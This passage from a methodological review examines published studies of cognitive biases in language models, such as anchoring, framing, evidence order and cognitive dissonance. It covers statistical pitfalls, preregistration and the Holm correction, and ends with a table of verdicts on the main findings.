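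Lin suggests testing at least about 20 models to get a stable estimate of how much models vary, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptions of those models only. Giving one model several personas, as the code-model study did, does not increase the number of models. A study of three models can still provide good evidence about those three if it uses many independent prompts.

### Searching until a bias appears

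All these calculations assume that the experimenter chose the analysis before seeing the results. Suppose a model has no bias, and an experimenter tries 20 unrelated wordings, each giving an average effect with a standard error of 5 points. The largest of the 20 effects will be about 9 points on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will be significant at the 5% level. Any wording that "worked" did so by chance, so its effect should vanish on new scenarios, which is another example of regression to the mean.

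Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, used models to simulate the same 85 survey participants in 252 ways, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the personal details provided and how the questions were grouped. In the real data, belief in a just world had a correlation of 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

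For one version of GPT-3.5, changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Chance could explain much of the variation among the first three, since a correlation from 85 people has a standard error of about 0.1. Chance is much less likely to explain the full range across the 252 versions, unless many of them produced nearly identical answers for most participants. Either way, a researcher who reported only the best match would give a false impression of accuracy. Cummins also reran a published simulation study in 66 ways, and the study's main measure of agreement with human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

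Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, examined studies in which models label texts, for instance by political position. They tested 2,361 hypotheses using labels from 18 models and several prompts. Of the hypotheses that showed no significant effect with human labels, 94.4% showed one with at least one combination of model and prompt. Some of those effects may be real but too small to detect with the human labels, so this figure probably overstates the rate of false positives. Even when researchers make a reasonable choice of model and prompt in good faith, they risk error. With the best models tested, such choices led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often because an effect was missed than because a false one was found.

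Choices made after data collection can also change the result. Nadaf calculated the share of harmful answers in one set of 700 as 45.4%, 50.4% or 58.3%, depending on whether the calculation averaged by prompt and whether it included answers close to the subject of the bad advice.

### Fixing the choices in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a bias experiment, the plan should name the exact models, prompts and temperature, the rules for excluding replies, the main statistic and the unit of inference. Prompts usually need trial and error, so Lin recommends registering the plan for developing and checking the test first, and then the plan for the final experiment.

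Nadaf's study shows why a study's plan should specify its main statistic. One experiment tested whether training a model on four kinds of bad advice together had a larger effect than merging four separately trained models. Training on them together had the larger effect when Nadaf measured how much more likely harmful answers had become (+12.6 units), but the smaller effect when the measure also accounted for changes in the likelihood of harmless answers (−9.2). Nadaf had chosen the first measure in advance and reported both, so readers can see that the conclusion depends on the measure.

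Held-out prompts protect against instructions whose wording happens to suit particular scenarios. The experimenter writes, say, 100 scenarios, refines the instructions on 30 of them, then freezes everything and runs the other 70 once. Paraphrases of a scenario must stay in the same group. If the experimenter looks at the 70 results and changes the wording again, a new test needs new scenarios.

When a plan includes several main tests, the Holm procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With four tests and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two results pass, but the third fails, although 0.03 would have been significant if it were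 the only test.

The correction should cover every test that the researcher could have chosen to report as the main finding, which is how Nadaf defines a family of tests. Lin advises keeping the main family small and labelling everything else as exploratory. No correction can account for tests that are left out of it, so researchers should also disclose the wordings, settings and models they tried and abandoned.

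## Which published findings on anchoring, framing and other biases hold up

Four recent studies cover most of the biases that researchers report in language models, apart from biases in self-assessment. After the checks from earlier sections, there is good evidence that the order of evidence affects GPT models' judgments of guilt, weaker evidence for framing effects, and little support for any overall rate of bias. The newest model in the studies is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so these results don't cover the best models of late 2026.

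### How often a random answer counts as biased

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests in *The Bias is in the Details*. They wrote 220 scenarios about eight biases, including anchoring and framing. They made 25 versions of each by changing elements such as names and numbers, and wrote every version at five levels of detail, which produced 27,500 prompts. They collected more than 2.8 million responses from 45 models, some of them run at several temperatures. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters.

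These percentages mean little without the rate that random choice would produce, which the paper does not report. That rate depends on how many of the answers count as biased. In one of the paper's examples, the user must choose between two surgeons, and one choice counts as biased, so random answers would be biased 50% of the time. In another, the user walks into a room where people are laughing and asks whether this is good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so random answers would be biased 67% of the time. If only one of three answers counts as biased, the rate is 33%.

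A random picker would therefore score between 33% and 67%, depending on the mix of questions. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored 57.3%, which is within this range, as is the average of about 36% across all models. Qwen2.5-0.5B may have no systematic bias and just be bad at answering the questions. o4-mini's 17.8% is below the range, so it was clearly not guessing, but some of its errors may still be ordinary mistakes.

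A researcher can separate bias from guessing by comparing how often a model gives the biased answer with how often it makes the opposite error. One of the questions asks whether a casually dressed man, a formally dressed man or either one is more likely to be a photographer. Suppose one model picks each answer a third of the time. Another picks the casually dressed man a third of the time and otherwise answers "either". Both give the stereotyped answer 33% of the time, but only the second model errs more often toward the stereotype than against it. Subtracting the share of counter-stereotyped answers from the share of stereotyped ones gives 0 for the first model and 33 points for the second.

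Knipper and colleagues also did not include control prompts without the trigger for the bias. In their framing example, one surgeon has an 11% mortality rate and the other an 83% success rate. Choosing the second surgeon counts as framing bias, because the first has an 89% success rate. But a model could also choose the second surgeon because it subtracts badly or favours the last option. Describing the first surgeon by an 89% success rate and the second by a 17% mortality rate would help tell these causes apart. A model swayed by the wording should then choose the first surgeon, while one that favours the last option should still choose the second. The paper also does not report reversing the order of the options.

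The scoring adds more uncertainty. A program inferred each model's choice from how closely parts of the reply matched each answer and whether positive or negative words appeared nearby. It classified each reply as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and the published rate is the biased share of all replies. A model that gave many unrelated replies would therefore look less biased.

Comparing models on the same questions is more informative than looking at each model's rate alone. DeepSeek released versions of several Qwen and Llama models that it had trained to reason at length, and their published scores can be compared with those of ordinary models of the same size and family.

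| Model family and size | Biased answers on framing, ordinary model (%) | Biased answers on framing, reasoning model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.8 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.5 | 17.4 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 39.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 58.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 30.3 | 28.3 |

The reasoning model did better in all six pairs. The framing questions came from only 30 scenarios, so if a model's rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 35 points, its average has a standard error of about 6 points, however many versions of each scenario it answers. Most of the differences between the paired models are much larger than that. However, a model can solve the surgeon question by subtraction, so the reasoning models may just be better at arithmetic and no less sensitive to wording.

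The claim about model size is weaker. According to the abstract, models with more than 32 billion parameters can reduce bias "in 39.5% of cases". That is the difference between 57.3% and 17.8%, so the figure probably compares the worst model with the best. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o4-mini. In the paper's regressions, size explained 20% of the variation in scores for one bias but at most 12% for each of the others, including only 2% for anchoring.

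### One textbook question per bias

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a January 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave 16 questions from the psychology literature to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. They asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5 and classified every reply as rational, human-like (the error that most people make) or other.

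In one study, larger and newer models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational answers about beliefs. For example, Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly correct answers to two of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly.

The 100 repetitions add little to this evidence. The paper gives detailed results for four models on 16 questions, and in 52 of the 64 combinations, all 100 replies fell into the same category. Park and colleagues found similar near-total agreement in GPT-3.5. The broader claim about preferences depends on six questions and four model families.

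One of the questions is a good test of framing because its two scenarios have the same final outcomes. In the first, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 (option A) and a certain $500 (option B). In the second, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 (A) and a certain loss of $500 (B). In both, A leads to either $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability, and B leads to $1,500. Most people choose B in the first scenario and A in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 runs, while Llama 3 70B chose B in both scenarios in every run.

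The human-like pattern requires switching from B to A, so a habit of choosing one letter cannot produce it. Random choice would produce it only 25% of the time. The three models' framing effect is therefore not a position artifact. But a habit of choosing B would be scored as rational, so Llama's perfect score may not reflect better judgment.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the question comes almost unchanged from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risks. Another result from Bini and colleagues suggests that knowledge of the theory can affect the answers. When they gave the models a summary of the paper's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described, rational answers to three prospect-theory questions fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Testing a new scenario with different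 amounts, and with the options in both orders, would show whether the framing effect extends beyond the original question.

The anchoring question also comes from a classic paper. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer in every run, Llama 3 70B gave the human-like answer in every run, and Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like answer in 57% of runs. One question is not enough to tell whether Llama 3 70B is generally prone to anchoring or simply did not know this answer.

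### Forecasts from new data

Bini and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results memorisation cannot explain. They used a computer to generate random sequences in which each value equals ρ times the previous value plus a random shock. They varied ρ, the persistence, from 0 (the last value has no bearing on the next) to 1 (the next value is the last one plus a shock). They then gave six models charts of these sequences and asked them to forecast later values. In an earlier study, people had behaved as if ρ were higher than it was, especially when it was low.

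The researchers inferred the persistence implied by each model's forecasts from how strongly those forecasts followed the latest value. For forecasts one step ahead, the implied persistence was close to the true value for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but too high for the smaller GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, as it is for people. This is good evidence because the data were new and the right answer was known.

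The larger models also seemed to overestimate persistence when they forecast five steps ahead. This result may come from the calculation. A forecast *s* steps ahead should rise by ρ to the power *s* for each point in the latest value, so

assumed persistence = (slope of forecasts on the latest value)^(1/*s*)

Suppose the true persistence is 0, but the forecasts rise by 0.01 for each point in the latest value. The assumed persistence is then 0.01 for forecasts one step ahead, but the fifth root of 0.01, or 0.40, for forecasts five steps ahead. A slope of 0.03 five steps ahead would give 0.50. The calculation turns a trivial slope into a large bias, mainly when the true persistence is low, which is the reported pattern. Publishing the slopes would show whether the larger models' forecasts were meaningfully wrong.

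This cannot explain every error by the larger models. When Bini and colleagues described the process that generated the data, the same three models overestimated persistence even one step ahead, where the calculation involves no root.

### Four families of bias and a random push

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (*CogBias*, April 2026) combined four existing datasets to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B at temperature 0. They report systematic biases in all four families of bias they tested, which they call judgment, information processing, social and response biases.

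| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgment: mean shift after a trigger (points out of 100) | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Information processing: choices that depend on order (%) | 30 | 56 | 66 |
| Social: correct answers to ambiguous questions (%) | 90.6 | 89.6 | 83.3 |
| Response: first option chosen (%) | 79.0 | 77.1 | 77.6 |

The judgment questions used the right basic design, with matched prompts that did or didn't include a trigger. But the average combines several biases, including anchoring and the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a failing project because of past spending). Some triggers should raise an answer and others should lower it. If half raised answers by 8 points and half lowered them by 8, the average would be zero despite strong biases. An average of −4.3 doesn't measure how biased a model is unless the analyst first reverses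 the sign wherever the bias predicts a lower answer.

In the information-processing test, the models compared pairs of texts in both orders. A model that picked at random each time would contradict itself on 50% of the pairs. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 30%, which could come from pairs so close that any small change would alter its choice. A rate clearly above 50% requires a tendency to favor one position. If each model judged 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, and only Qwen's 66% would be clearly above 50%.

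The response measure compares the share of first options chosen with a chance rate of 36.8%. Rates near 78% look like a strong position habit, but a popular answer that happened to come first would have the same effect. Counterbalancing would separate the two. One of the paper's other measures has a related fault. It scores position independence as

1 − 2 × |share of first options − 0.5|

A model that chose at random would pick the first option 36.8% of the time and score 0.74, while a model that favoured the first option enough to pick it 50% of the time would score a perfect 1.

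The social questions provide little evidence of bias. The right answer to each ambiguous question was that the text did not give enough information, and the models chose it 83% to 91% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe stereotype bias as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that all four families showed systematic bias.

They also looked for the biases inside Llama and Qwen by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias. The probe was right about 98% of the time on average. An earlier version had scored above 99%, but they realised that it was only detecting whether the prompt contained an instruction to think carefully. In the improved version, both prompts contained an instruction. For example, one stated that earlier cases often predict future performance, and the other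 stated that they do not. The probe could still succeed by detecting which statement the model had read, even if the statement did not affect the model's answers.

Huang and colleagues ran a more informative test by altering the models' internal activity along the directions they had found. Biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, but altering the activity in random directions also reduced the bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. The researchers deserve credit for reporting this control, but it leaves little evidence that they had located the biases.

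### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Matched prompts were easier to make in a study of legal judgment. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, and the researchers tested both orders. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) in 720 trials. In half of the trials, on average, the model also gave a rating after the first passage. The researchers compared the results with 715 ratings from 120 people, many of them judges, prosecutors or defence attorneys, who had read the same cases in an earlier study.

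| Respondent | Ratings per trial | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | +0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | +1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | +1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | +1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | +0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | +0.60 |

Ratings were higher when the incriminating passage came last, by an average of 1.3 points for people, 1.5 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. A tendency to choose high or low numbers cannot explain the difference, because it would affect both orders equally. Repeating the experiment at a temperature of 0.2 gave nearly the same results.

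The experimenters tried three other sets of instructions. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the effect by 0.32 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. Both models showed an effect in the same direction under all four sets of instructions.

The main weakness is that the study used only six cases. Bessis and colleagues treated the 720 trials as independent, which is reasonable for a claim about those six cases, but a claim about criminal cases in general rests on only six observations. If the true effect varied between cases with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the average would be about 0.2. GPT-4o's effect of 1.5 points would still be clearly statistically significant, but GPT-5.2's effect of 0.4 would not.

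The comparison is good evidence that GPT-5.2 is less sensitive to order than GPT-4o on these cases, but weak evidence of a general trend, since it involves only one pair of models from one company. Bessis and colleagues note that reversing the passages also changes how far each one is from the final question. Adding neutral text between the evidence and the question would help show whether distance matters separately from order.

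Asking people for an extra rating before the final one made the last passage more influential. It lowered the final rating when the exonerating passage came last and raised it when the incriminating passage did. With GPT-4o, the extra rating raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. GPT-5.2's final rating changed noticeably in only one order. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have been influenced by its own first number. They propose replacing the first rating with a question unrelated to guilt to test whether any extra question has the same effect.

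### GPT-4o and cognitive dissonance

A model's earlier output also matters in the claim that language models show human-like cognitive dissonance. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort that people are thought to feel when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and they may relieve it by changing those attitudes. In classic experiments, people who write an essay against their own opinion move toward the essay's position, especially if they feel that they chose to write it.

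*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered studies of GPT-4o. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin and then evaluated him. Its evaluations shifted toward the essay's position, and shifted much further when the prompt implied that it could choose which essay to write. The researchers interpreted this as a functional analogue of a human-like self.

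Using both positive and negative essays rules out a general drift toward praise or criticism as the cause. But the essay is still in the conversation when the model gives its evaluation, and models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. This tendency could explain the basic effect without dissonance or a self.

Chen and Risen's point that a choice reveals an existing preference also applies to the role of choice here. Someone who chooses to write an essay praising a politician probably likes the politician, while someone told to write it may not. A model that has learned this from ordinary text should predict a more favourable evaluation after a chosen essay than after an assigned one. The psychologist Daryl Bem made a similar argument about people in 1967, when he showed that observers who had only read a description of a dissonance experiment could predict its results.

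An experimenter could test this by showing GPT-4o the same essays and description of the choice, presented as another person's, and asking it to predict that person's evaluation. If choice had the same effect on these predictions, inference from the text would be enough to explain the result. If choice affected the model's evaluation much more after its own essay, the result would be harder to dismiss. Such a difference is possible, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in their own answers.

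The claim also needs more topics and more models, since both studies concern one politician and one model.

### Changing the persona

If a bias is a stable property of a model, it should survive small changes in how the experimenter describes the model's role. Bini and colleagues tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking the models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers about preferences by only 4.3 percentage points on average, and asking them to think of themselves as real-world retail investors lowered it by only 3.9.

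In one experiment from an August 2026 preprint, a model had to say which of several lines matched another in length after other participants had all given the same wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B almost never followed the group. It did so 46% of the time when the prompt named the famous experiment the task was based on and a sentence described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate fell to 4%. Across the preprint's experiments, a one-sentence persona removed some effects, weakened others and reversed others.

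The finding is a useful warning, but it does not show that personality causes bias, because a persona sentence about valuing group harmony is close to an instruction to agree with the group. A better test would describe the persona through behaviour unrelated to the task, such as often volunteering at a food bank. Most of the experiments also used only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

### When a supposed bias is a reasonable answer

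Even an effect that survives all these checks may not be an error. In *Cognitive Bias in Large Language Models* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that some of the biases researchers attribute to language models are reasonable responses to the information in the prompt. He accepts that others are real and worth reducing.

Anchoring is a good test of this argument, because a number in a prompt may be a useful hint. Suppose a model combines its own estimate with the number it reads, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The best combination is

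answer = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × number in the prompt

*w* = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (hint's error)²)

where each error is a standard deviation, and the two errors are independent. If the model's own estimate has an error of 2 and the hint has an error of 20, *w* is 0.01 and the model should almost ignore the hint. If its own estimate has an error of 40, *w* is 0.80 and it should rely mostly on the hint. The same sensible rule can therefore produce no anchoring on one question and strong anchoring on another.

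The August preprint found that an anchor did not move gpt-oss-120B's typical estimate of facts it knew. For invented quantities, the estimate shifted by 90% to 101% of the change in the anchor. Using the anchor in that case is hard to call irrational, since it was the only information the model had about the quantity. People, by contrast, are often pulled part of the way toward an anchor even when they know something about the answer.

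Thorstad's argument does not justify every case of anchoring. One example from Knipper and colleagues mentions 130,000 travellers on Florida's interstates and then asks how many people live in the state. If a model has learned that the population is above 20 million, the traveller count does not justify an answer in the hundreds of thousands. The argument also fails if the prompt makes clear that the number is random, as in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, where it came from a wheel of fortune. A random number has no value as a hint, so *w* should be zero.

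An experimenter can therefore measure the unreasonable part directly by asking each question with a high and a low number, presenting each number once as an expert's estimate and once as the result of a random draw. Suppose switching from the low number to the high one changes the model's answer by 40 points when the numbers come from an expert and by 8 points when they are random. The 8 points are evidence of bias if they exceed the noise floor, and the other 32 may be sensible use of advice. None of the four studies reports this comparison.

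The argument applies even more strongly to another of the examples from Knipper and colleagues. One of two people is an electrician and the other is a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, and the other wears dress trousers and a shirt. The paper counts it as representativeness bias to say that the smartly dressed person is the therapist, because either is supposedly equally likely. But clothes are evidence about occupation. Suppose 60% of electricians wear overalls to such a meeting and 10% dress smartly, while 2% of therapists wear overalls and 60% dress smartly. The smartly dressed person is then the therapist with a probability of

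(0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 99%

The "biased" answer is correct unless the question asks what is certain. Representativeness had one of the highest rates of biased answers in the study, and questions like this may be part of the reason.

Choices involving risk raise a similar problem. Knipper and colleagues treat preferring a certain 100 coins to a gamble worth 150 on average as a bias. But a cautious person could prefer the certain coins without making a mistake, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Bini and colleagues avoid this objection by using two scenarios that offer the same final amounts. Cautious and bold respondents could each choose consistently across both scenarios, so making a different choice in each is much better evidence of a framing effect.

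The effect of evidence order falls in between. Bessis and colleagues point out that later statements in ordinary writing often correct or conclude earlier ones, so a model may have learned to give them more weight. That could be sensible when reading a news report, but not when judging a case file whose order is arbitrary. If researchers told the model that the order was random, any remaining effect would be an error.

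### What a surviving effect may be called

A well-controlled effect can support claims of very different strength. Lin ranks research on language models from least to most ambitious: describing what a model does, using it to simulate people, and treating it as a model of human cognition. Each requires more evidence than the one before.

A descriptive claim about a model needs a reliable measurement and proper controls. One such claim, that GPT-4o gives higher guilt ratings when incriminating evidence comes last, is well supported. It doesn't cover why the model does this or whether people do the same.

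A simulation has to match people, including how they differ from each other and respond to changes in the experiment. GPT-4o matched the size of the human order effect in the legal study fairly well. But it reacted differently to the extra rating, so a researcher using it in place of jurors to study staged decisions would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Newer models that judge better can also be worse substitutes for people. GPT-5.2's order effect was about a third as large as the human one.

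A model can match people's answers closely on familiar questions and still respond differently from people when a question's meaning changes. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. As an invented example, a man might break a window to rob a house in one version and to rescue a child in the other. After such rewordings, models' answers diverged noticeably from people's, even for Centaur, a model trained specifically on the results of psychology experiments.

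This is a different problem from noise. The earlier checks test whether a model's answers change when the meaning of a question stays the same, while this one tests whether they change enough when the meaning changes. A convincing simulation must pass both, and the experimenter should collect new human answers to the changed questions rather than assume them. The study does not rule out that models might simulate people on some tasks, but researchers would need to check each kind of task.

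A claim about cognition requires evidence that the same kind of process produces the behaviour in models and people. Similar averages are not enough, as the noise and hedging accounts of probability judgment showed. Researchers need to test predictions that differ between possible causes, or change one suspected cause while holding the others fixed. Bessis and colleagues explicitly present their effects as descriptive and do not claim a mechanism. The dissonance study goes beyond description by invoking a self, which its evidence does not support.

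The word "bias" is safest when used only to describe behavior. A researcher can call an order effect a bias because the order was irrelevant, without suggesting that the model forgets early evidence as a juror might. Names such as "loss aversion" and "cognitive dissonance" include an explanation, so using them requires stronger evidence.

### Verdicts on the main findings

| Finding | Verdict | Reason |
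| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate guilt higher when incriminating evidence comes last | Supported for the six cases tested | The effect appeared in both models under all four sets of instructions |
| Newer models are less sensitive to the order of evidence | Partly supported | GPT-5.2 improved clearly on GPT-4o, but this is one pair of models and six cases |
| Wording a choice as a gain or a loss changes the answers of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro | Partly supported | A letter habit cannot explain the switch, but the evidence is one famous question |
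| Some smaller models overestimate persistence in short-term forecasts | Supported | The data were new and the correct answer was known |
| Larger models overestimate persistence in longer forecasts | Unsettled | Taking a fifth root can turn a trivial slope into a large bias |
| Reasoning models make fewer framing errors | Partly supported | All six pairs agree, but better arithmetic could explain it |
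| Models are biased in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases | Unsettled | Random choice could score between 33% and 67%, and some "biased" answers are reasonable |
| Language models are prone to anchoring | Unsettled | Results vary by model and question, and using the number is sometimes sensible |
| Biases correspond to specific directions inside a model | Unsettled | Random directions reduced bias almost as much |
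| GPT-4o shows cognitive dissonance | Unsettled | The model may infer an attitude from the essay and the choice, and the studies used one topic |
| A one-sentence persona can remove, weaken or reverse a bias | Partly supported | Some effects were large, but the sentence was close to an instruction and most tests used one model |
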